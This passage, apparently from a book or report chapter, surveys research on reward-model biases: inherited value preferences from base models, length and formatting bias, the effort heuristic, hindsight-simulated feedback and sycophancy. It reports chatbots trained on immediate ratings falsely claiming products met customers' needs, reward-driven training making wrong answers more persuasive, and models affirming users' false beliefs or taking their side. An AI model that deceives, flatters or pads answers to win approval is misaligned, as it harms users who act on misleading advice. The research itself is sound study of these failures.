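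To guard against both unsafe answers and needless refusals, a dataset needs some pairs in which refusal is right and others in which it is wrong. NVIDIA built such pairs for *Nemotron 3 Nano*. For harmful prompts, it obtained unsafe answers from models, either directly or with jailbreaks, and always ranked a safe answer above them. For harmless prompts, it always ranked a helpful answer above a needless refusal produced with refusal templates. A reward model has to take the prompt into account to rank these pairs correctly, because giving refusal the same weight everywhere would get many of them wrong.

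## What the reward model inherits from its language model

Preference data never cover every behaviour, but a reward model can score any answer, including answers unlike any in its training pairs. It can do this because it usually starts as a language model that has already learned a great deal about text. Some of the weight it gives to different behaviours therefore comes from this earlier training rather than from the preference labels.

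### How earlier learning fills the gaps

A language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and its last layer converts that list into probabilities for the next word. In a reward model, a new output layer converts the list into a score instead:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h is the hidden representation at the end of answer y to prompt x, and u is the list of weights in the new layer. This has the same form as the linear reward model described earlier, except that nobody chose the features. Before the reward model is trained on any labels, h already reflects what the language model has learned about tone, topic and meaning.

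Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive how training on one pair changes the score of an answer that is not in the data. If only the new layer changes, the score of the new answer changes by

step size × (1 − p) × h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where p is the predicted probability of the label, as before. The score rises if the new answer's representation matches the chosen answer's more closely than the rejected one's.

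The language model determines how much weight a reward model gives to flattery when no pair in the data contains it. Suppose a labeller chooses a warm answer over a cold one. For a flattering answer, the product of the representations in the formula is 0.8 in one language model, which represents flattery and warmth similarly, and 0.2 in another. With a step size of 1 and p at 0.5, the same label raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4 in a reward model built on the first and by 0.1 in one built on the second.

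Developers usually train all the parameters, so h changes too, but Razin and colleagues also trained all the parameters and their results still matched the prediction. They trained reward models on prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. Four handwritten answers expressing agreement were always chosen, and four expressing disagreement were always rejected. The reward models then ranked reworded versions of these answers correctly every time, while the implicit rewards that DPO uses ranked only about 2% correctly. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words, and making one wording more likely can make another wording with the same meaning less likely.

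Skills carry over in the same way. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 different language models on the same preference data. Replacing the usual choice, a model from Meta's Llama 3 family, with the best alternative of similar size improved RewardBench performance by 3% to 14%. Earlier fine-tuning also mattered. A reward model built on the raw version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7 on the safety questions, while one built on a version already fine-tuned on example answers scored 84.9. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better in mathematics than those built on Llama models ten times as large.

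### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

It is useful for a reward model to inherit skill from its language model, but the values it favours are supposed to come from preference labels. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined what ten open reward models value by scoring every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a fragment of computer code. The reward models were built either on Llama 3 models, which have about 128,000 tokens, or on Google's Gemma 2 models, which have about 256,000. Scoring every token gives a complete ranking, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which words matter.

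The same developer trained two of these reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "felicity" and "wonder". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

Across all ten reward models, the choice of language model on its own accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. In a regression that included both the language model and position on the RewardBench leaderboard, leaderboard position was a much stronger predictor, though the language model still added a little predictive power. Ten reward models are too few to separate the two effects cleanly, because the three highest on the leaderboard were all large Gemma-based models.

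### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the contrast between love and freedom using a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two categories. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals and includes words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers forming and maintaining relationships and includes words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

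In one study, ten leading open reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, scored the dictionary's nouns as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in varying words. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing, as they should if the scores reflect what the models treat as good. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

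The preference is relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The researchers also tested words from five moral categories. Llama-based models ranked words related to authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words related to care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. This is hard to interpret as a moral preference and suggests that some words score well for reasons unrelated to the question.

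### Tracing the difference to word probabilities

The ten reward models had different developers and training data, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in the language models they were built on. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to each of 82 nouns as an answer to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and this again reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. The difference appeared both in the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions and in the raw versions that had only learned to predict text, so it was present before any preference training.

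A second method treats the difference between two language models as a reward. Christian and colleagues derive the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, although Llama wasn't trained from Gemma. They use DPO's implicit reward, with Gemma as the base policy and Llama as the trained one, so a token's reward depends on the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for it.

In practice, this logarithm gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever produce. If Llama gives a token a probability of one in a billion and Gemma one in a trillion, the logarithm is 6.9. For a word with probabilities of 40% and 20%, it is only 0.69. The researchers therefore multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

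implicit reward score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. The common word now scores 0.21 and the rare token practically zero. The weighting departs from the theory, so the researchers checked that it worked. They trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words of authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and all ten came out among the ten tokens with the highest scores.

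In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

The difference in word probabilities must reach the scores through the hidden representations, because a standard reward model no longer has the layer that produced the probabilities. The researchers did not identify how these representations carry the difference.

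### Whether more preference data removes it

To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. It then narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training with a gap remaining, so more passes over the same pairs would probably not have closed it.

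The researchers also trained models on 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs from a second source. More pairs helped, but mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000. The source of the data mattered little.

Two other results show that 100,000 pairs is not a reliable threshold. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and the gap between them and the others remained even with the most training data. Two reward models from another developer, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That developer used a training method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its preferences.

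The results fit the earlier point about behaviours that the labels cannot separate. If few pairs compare a freedom-minded answer with a family-minded one, the labels barely constrain the trade-off between them, and the reward model keeps the language model's initial weighting. The researchers did not count such pairs, so this explanation is untested.

### Why common words score higher

Reward models may also inherit a preference for common words. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues compared each word's score with how often it occurs in written and spoken English. In most reward models, more common words scored higher. The researchers compare this to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to prefer things just because they have encountered them more often.

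Part of the effect has a more ordinary explanation. Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and they are better answers to a question about the best thing ever. The researchers therefore repeated the regression with a rating of each word's sentiment (how positive or negative it is) included. The table shows how many of the ten reward models had a statistically significant positive effect of frequency.

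| Prompt | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "Greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "Worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

For "best", the control removed most of the evidence, but for "worst" it slightly strengthened the evidence. This makes sense because common positive words are bad answers to the "worst" question and would have hidden some of the effect without the control. The results for "worst" support the researchers' conclusion that the effect survives the control, but the results for "best" support it only weakly.

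They suggest that the rest comes from the language model, which learned to assign common words higher probability. Labellers could also be responsible. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer answers to which a language model gives higher probability, even among equally correct ones, so a reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would share the bias. Language models used as labellers may add to it, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes a similar preference for predictable text in language models that act as judges, and reports that post-training barely changes it. Scores from finished reward models cannot separate these explanations.

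In any case, this is frequency in the English language, not prevalence among preference pairs.

### From single words to full answers

A one-word answer cannot be padded, well organised or carefully argued, so these scores don't measure how reward models treat most of the behaviours that matter in a conversation. One-word answers are also unlike most of the text on which reward models train, which seems to explain some of the results. The Gemma-based model from the same-developer pair ranked "miraculous" above "miracle", although only the second is grammatical as an answer. Words for minority groups were among the lowest-scoring answers even to the question about the greatest thing. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in rejected answers during safety training, and a single word has no context to show that its use is harmless.

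The same researchers also tried longer answers, repeatedly swapping tokens to raise or lower the score. The best short sequences again featured love and life, but the longer ones were mostly ungrammatical strings that no chat model would write. They describe this as a proof of concept and did not formally test whether the single-word effects persist in longer answers.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, provide better evidence about full answers. They used five reward models to score 4,800 answers to realistic prompts, and measured how likely each answer was under each of ten language models relative to the other nine. The correlation between this relative likelihood and the reward averaged about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking of scores. Reward models therefore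 respond to the styles of particular language models in ordinary text, but usually weakly. This response may not be inherited, since reward models can also learn from the preference data which cues indicate that a particular model wrote an answer.

Two of the tested reward models were trained with the same pipeline but built on different language models. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, the one built on Qwen3 8B favoured that answer 24% of the time, and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B favoured it 31% of the time. This is only one comparison, but the behaviour matters to users.

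Chat models also retain some influence from the language model they were trained from. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) compared policies trained from two language models, with two preference datasets and two training methods. According to Christian and colleagues' summary of the results, differences due to the starting model were largest at the start of training and narrowed as it went on, but did not disappear.

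Developers could try to offset an inherited preference by building the reward model and the policy from different model families. But when Malik and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning, reward models that didn't share the policy's starting model often failed to improve it, even if they had scored well on the benchmark. Using the same family avoids that problem, but the KL penalty then keeps the policy close to a model whose preferences the reward model may share.

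## Length, formatting and other signs of effort

Reward models often score long, neatly organised answers highly. Such answers look like careful work, which fits the guess that reward models weight behaviours by how much effort they appear to take. But the effort an answer appears to have taken can differ from the effort it took, and both can differ from its quality.

Effort spent is the work that went into an answer, such as the computation a reasoning model uses before it replies. Effort displayed is what a reader takes as a sign of work, such as length, headings or technical vocabulary. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* defines perceived effort as a judgement of the time, energy and thought behind something, independent of its objective quality. Effort displayed can differ from effort spent, since a language model can pad an answer with almost no extra work and a reasoning model can work for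 minutes and return a single number.

More effort doesn't guarantee better work from people either. *Work More, Then Feel More* reports an experiment in which people who had to put more effort into writing an advertising slogan rated their own slogan higher (4.84) than people who had an easier task (3.95). Independent judges saw no difference between the two groups' slogans.

### The effort heuristic

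The effort heuristic is the habit of judging quality by apparent effort. Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues tested it in *The Effort Heuristic* (2004) by giving people different accounts of how long the same work took to make. Readers rated a poem higher if they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it instead of 4. Viewers of two paintings tended to prefer the one they were told had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on this information as much as novices did. In a third experiment, people rated medieval armour higher if they believed the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it instead of 15, and the effect was larger when they saw only a low-resolution image.

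Judging quality by effort is often sensible. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* points out that quality can be hard to assess, and that paintings or books that took longer are usually better, other things being equal. Labellers who cannot easily check the facts might well rely on signs of effort instead.

The evidence for the heuristic is weaker than its fame suggests. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments. They confirmed the result for paintings, but their first attempt at the poem experiment failed and a revised version gave mixed results. They did not repeat the armour experiment. That experiment is the most relevant to labelling because a labeller who can't check an answer is in much the same position as someone looking at a blurred picture. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and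 untalented artists*, had already found that the inference depended heavily on whether they had primed people to think that good art takes effort or talent.

### Do labellers reward effort?

No published experiment appears to have varied only the apparent effort behind two AI answers and recorded which one labellers preferred. The nearest evidence comes from studies of response time. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) delayed answers from a single language model by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than people who waited longer did, and as less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did. Waiting 20 seconds instead of 9 did not raise the ratings further, and it frustrated some participants.

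*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer that the same model had given to the same prompt. It chose at random between the stored answer and a fresh one. Fresh answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while stored answers typically appeared in a fraction of a second.

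Visitors voted on 265 of the texts in both forms. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared all at once.

Readers may favour text that appears gradually because they credit work they can see, or because it is easier to follow. Chen and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations. They suggest telling half the readers that software sets the pace, which should weaken the effect if readers are inferring effort but not if they find the text easier to read. Among answers that appeared gradually, readers gave no detectable extra credit to slower ones. The estimated effect of doubling the wait ranged from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4.

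A reward model receives only the text, so differences in delivery would add noise to the labels. They could change how the model weights a behaviour only if delivery varied with some property of the text, for instance if short answers tended to appear all at once.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked people directly about effort. Participants chose to receive a sympathetic reply from a human or an AI, then rated it. In one experiment, replies that participants rated one point more effortful on a five-point scale scored 0.80 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. The link was weaker for AI replies (0.59) than for human ones (1.00). Wenger and colleagues didn't vary the effort, so a reply may have seemed effortful because it was good.

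It is still a hypothesis that labellers of AI answers use the effort heuristic, and their preference for longer answers can be explained without it. One labeller may pick the longer answer because it looks like more work and another because it looks more complete, but the reward model receives the same label from both. Researchers can still test whether a reward model favours signs of effort when the substance stays the same.

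### Length, the best-known case

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), which later papers on reward-model bias routinely cite, found that length was correlated with the labels in preference datasets. Length still strongly predicts votes. On compar:IA, a roughly 2.7-fold increase in an answer's length relative to its rival's was associated with a rise of 13.9 percentage points in its chance of winning, and in PRISM length had the largest weight of any feature measured.

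These associations don't separate length from content, which requires counterfactual pairs.

### Edited pairs for five behaviours

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one behaviour, then rewrite the result to reduce that behaviour. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both would carry any traces that rewriting leaves.

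Each behaviour had 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions each expressed an opinion, and the vagueness questions concerned research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. Four open reward models, all trained on the public Skywork collection of preference data, scored the pairs. Three chat models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also judged them. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict was the standard.

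Across the five behaviours, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, but the behaviours differed a great deal:

- **Structure:** The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. People liked it about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 13% of pairs.
- **Length:** The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and people 33.7%.
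- **Jargon:** The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%. They disagreed on more than half the pairs.
- **Vagueness:** The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, and again disagreed with people on more than half the pairs.
- **Sycophancy:** The reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, although they disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. The chat models chose it about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

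The result for jargon is worse than the difference between 47.5% and 20.9% suggests. Two judges who independently picked the jargon version at those rates would disagree on 49% of pairs. The reward models therefore predicted which jargon-heavy answers people would accept no better than random choices made at the same rate.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the difference in each behaviour between two answers correlated with the choice between them. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, a slight preference against the exaggerated behaviours, and +0.36 for a reward model, a clear preference for them.

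The human verdicts are more reliable for some behaviours than for others. The researchers scored agreement as 1 when all three judges chose the same answer and as two thirds when they split two to one, so judges choosing at random between the two answers would average 75%. After the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, the judges averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. This comparison with chance is rough because judges could also declare a tie, but some of the disagreement between reward models and people on these two behaviours is probably noise in the human votes. Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 85.7%, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge.

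### What the training labels explain

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. Labellers chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The researchers argue that reward models learn such patterns as shortcuts and may exaggerate them.

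The rise from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% on the edited pairs does not by itself prove that the reward model exaggerates the preference for structure. If structure were the only feature, a win rate of 65.5% would give it a fitted weight of ln(0.655/0.345) ≈ 0.64. Given two otherwise identical answers, a reward model with that weight would always score the structured one higher, and the higher score wins however small the gap. The share of pairs in which one version scores higher shows the direction of the model's preference, but not the size of the weight.

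The training labels best explain how reward models treated structure, which had the larger of the two reported imbalances, but reward models and people already agreed most on structure. The labels slightly favoured jargon, yet reward models chose it less than half the time. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation in the training labels was close to the correlation among the people who judged the edited pairs. The labels therefore don't obviously explain why reward models favoured longer and vaguer answers when people did not.

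The counts also don't explain why labellers chose the structured answers, which may have been better in other ways. All four reward models were trained on the same collection, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the data from the effects of the fitting procedure or the underlying language models. Training otherwise identical reward models on data with and without the imbalance would be a stronger test.

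### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models. They selected training pairs in which neither answer showed a given behaviour, such as padding, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer only. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per behaviour, with some extra examples from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon.

The reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

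| Behaviour | Exaggerated version chosen | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

The repair made reward models choose longer answers less often, but it did not detectably increase how often their choices on length matched people's. Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. That improvement may partly reflect the reward models learning to recognise how GPT-4o writes jargon or vague prose, because GPT-4o wrote both the new training pairs and the test pairs.

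The update rule for a linear reward model helps explain the slight rise in disagreement on structure. In every added pair, only the rejected answer has the behaviour, so each pair lowers the behaviour's weight. The reward models initially favoured structure about as much as people did, so lowering its weight could only increase the disagreement.

### When length carries content

A longer answer often contains more useful information, so a reward model that ignored length might judge worse. Even the edited pairs don't fully separate length from useful content. In one example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version is wordy but adds information, suggesting jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentioning lower cortisol. People still preferred the shorter version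 in about two thirds of the length pairs, so extra detail of this kind didn't usually make up for the wordiness.

Whether length helps a reward model depends on what else the model can detect. Suppose it can identify the better answer in 60% of pairs but can't distinguish the answers in the other 40%, and that the longer answer is better in 70% of those uncertain pairs. Using length as a tiebreaker gives an accuracy of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%, while choosing at random gives 80%, which is 8 points lower. But if the policy learns to pad its answers, the longer answer might be better in only 40% of the uncertain pairs. Accuracy with length would then fall to 76%, below the 80% from ignoring it.

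Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, tested reward models on RM-Bench, where surface cues are a poor guide to quality on the hard items. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen3-4B got 91.3% of the easy items right but only 41.3% of the hard ones. An older model trained by Skywork's developers on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 89.0% to 46.6%. Weak judgement alone would bring accuracy down towards chance, which is 50%, so the lower scores suggest that the cues were leading the models to the wrong answer.

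For each training pair, Liu and colleagues make versions of the chosen answer with its formatting, wordiness or stock phrases neutralised, and measure how much the score gap over the rejected answer changes. If the gap barely changes, the pair keeps nearly its full influence, even if the chosen answer is long or well formatted. If the gap falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the pair counts for 0.6 of an ordinary one. Pairs in which the rejected answer overtakes the chosen one lose more influence, but every pair keeps at least a tenth.

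This raised accuracy on the hard items from 41.3% to 50.0% and left accuracy on the easy items almost unchanged at 91.1%. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the hard items rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. When the researchers calculated the pairs' influence only once, before training, overall accuracy fell from 69.0% to 66.4%, below that of the ordinary reward model. They think useful pairs lost influence because the untrained model could not yet show which cues it would come to rely on.

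Correcting for surface cues need not reduce accuracy, but a crude correction can. Penalising length directly during policy training carries a different risk. When Lamparth and colleagues did this, the answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### Rubrics that count what is present

A written rubric made up mostly of things to include can reward length indirectly, even if no criterion mentions length. Rubrics can end up this way because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than everything it should leave out.

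Suppose a user asks which laptop to buy for travelling, and the answer is graded on a rubric of ten criteria worth one point each. An answer earns nine of the points by mentioning particular topics, such as battery life, weight or the warranty, and the tenth by leaving out irrelevant material. An answer that covers only the four topics this traveller needs scores 5. A rambling answer that covers all nine scores 9, even though the traveller has to search it for the four that matter.

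The policy writes without access to the rubric, which strengthens the incentive to pad. If an extra remark has a 20% chance of matching one of the unmet criteria, it adds 0.2 points on average. The answer might lose its one point for avoiding irrelevant material, but only once. After that, further remarks can raise the score but not lower it. A deduction that grew with the amount of irrelevant material would continue to discourage each addition, as would a conciseness bonus like the one NVIDIA used for Nemotron-Cascade 2.

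## Whether the weights follow approval or benefit

A traveller who asks which laptop to buy will learn only later whether it was a good choice. A reward model trained on labels given before then will favour beneficial behaviours only to the extent that approval predicts benefit. Several recent studies have compared ratings with later effects, and in some the two moved in opposite directions.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

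Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the difference between approval and benefit mathematically. They define a user's utility as the total value of what happens after a conversation:

U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does, and r is how much the user values the result. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less.

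When the conversation ends, the user can only estimate U. Foresight value is the utility the user expects at that moment, based on their beliefs. Hindsight value is the expected utility according to a source that the conversation has not influenced. In this paper, that source is a world model, a language model that predicts outcomes without seeing the conversation. Both values depend on what the user does next, but only foresight value depends on how the user thinks it will turn out, which a chatbot's answer can change.

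Suppose a user wants an 8K television, but none is on sale. Buying a suitable set at the lowest price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. After a truthful answer, the user buys nothing, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. After a false answer, the user is 90% sure that one set is 8K and buys it. The foresight value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1 because the set is unsuitable. A labeller who judges by foresight will choose the false answer.

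The same distinction applies to weights. Linear reliance, the regression weight defined earlier, is a linear function of the scores. For any fixed set of answers and list of behaviours, therefore,

weight under foresight = weight under hindsight + weight on the gap

where the gap is foresight value minus hindsight value. A behaviour can earn approval by making users better off or by making them too optimistic. If it does not affect the gap, labels collected at the time of reading give it the right weight.

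### Judging an answer after its outcome

Liang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which a judge sees a simulated outcome before choosing between two answers. They use simulation because waiting for real outcomes would be slow and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical.

For training, the researchers simulated people with a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which acted as user, judge and world model. As the user, it asked a smaller chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot could see, then chose one product or none. The simulation revealed whether the choice met the user's requirement, and the judge compared two such encounters. In the control condition, the judge compared them without learning the outcome. The researchers collected 11,000 preference pairs for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and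 choosing an online course.

The table gives the shopping results for a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B. Ratings and utility both run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | After simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

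With immediate feedback, the chatbots earned nearly perfect ratings but left the average user worse off than if they had bought nothing. The average utility was −0.71, and the lowest possible score is −1, for an unsuitable purchase, so at least 71% of the simulated users bought something unsuitable. In one example, a chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

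Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings labels closer to true utility. If the judge sees N further steps, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when the judge sees nothing beyond the conversation, 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the simulation, but when the researchers tested a weaker world model, the one on which the chatbot was built, utility under reinforcement learning still reached 0.12. The chatbot gains nothing by misleading a world model that isn't given the conversation, though the world model can still be wrong.

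The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, both based on Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to keep the item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
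| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, the ratings differed by 0.05 points, with a standard error of about 0.14, so labels collected then would hardly have distinguished a chatbot that most buyers regretted trusting from one that served them fairly well.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a consistent earlier finding, that this kind of training can make wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. RLHS adds a measure of what users lose by believing such answers, and a way to change the feedback. The benefits extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama 3 8B, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on simulated hindsight.

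Benefit was easy to measure in the shop because each user had a clear requirement and could learn immediately whether the purchase met it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with several stages may need a more elaborate simulation.

### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They studied disempowerment, which they define as having false beliefs, making value judgements that are not truly one's own, or acting against one's values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly classified each conversation's potential for three kinds of harm:

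- Reality distortion: for example, Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion: a user relies on Claude to decide who is right or whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion: a user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending messages exactly as Claude wrote them.

One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each harm. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which leaves considerable room for error on a four-level scale.

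Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

To find out whether users approved, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up in each category with the share across all rated conversations. They also looked for signs of actualised harm, meaning that a user had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

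| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actualised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The researchers attribute the low ratings to regret. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, saw it go badly and came back to complain that it didn't sound like them, so they rated it knowing how it had turned out. People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, so they had no reason to withdraw their approval. Later feedback can correct a weight only if the user recognises what went wrong.

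Part of the fall in ratings comes from the method. The classifier treated expressions of regret as evidence of actualised harm, so it tended to select dissatisfied users and miss people who acted on bad advice but never returned. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The pattern was similar across subjects, however, so a difference in topics alone probably does not explain the fall.

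Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, that was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts, such as requests to be told what to do, that were designed to invite disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each prompt, and a second model judged which were disempowering. The researchers then used the preference model for best-of-N selection among the answers.

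Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. The preference model therefore gave disempowerment an average weight near zero on these prompts, though this average may hide opposite preferences on different prompts. The users' ratings suggested that the weight would be positive, but a negative weight would better serve their long-term interests. The judge also sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference.

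### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people different answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this for advice about personal conflicts.

In one study, 11 language models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, on average. When given Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

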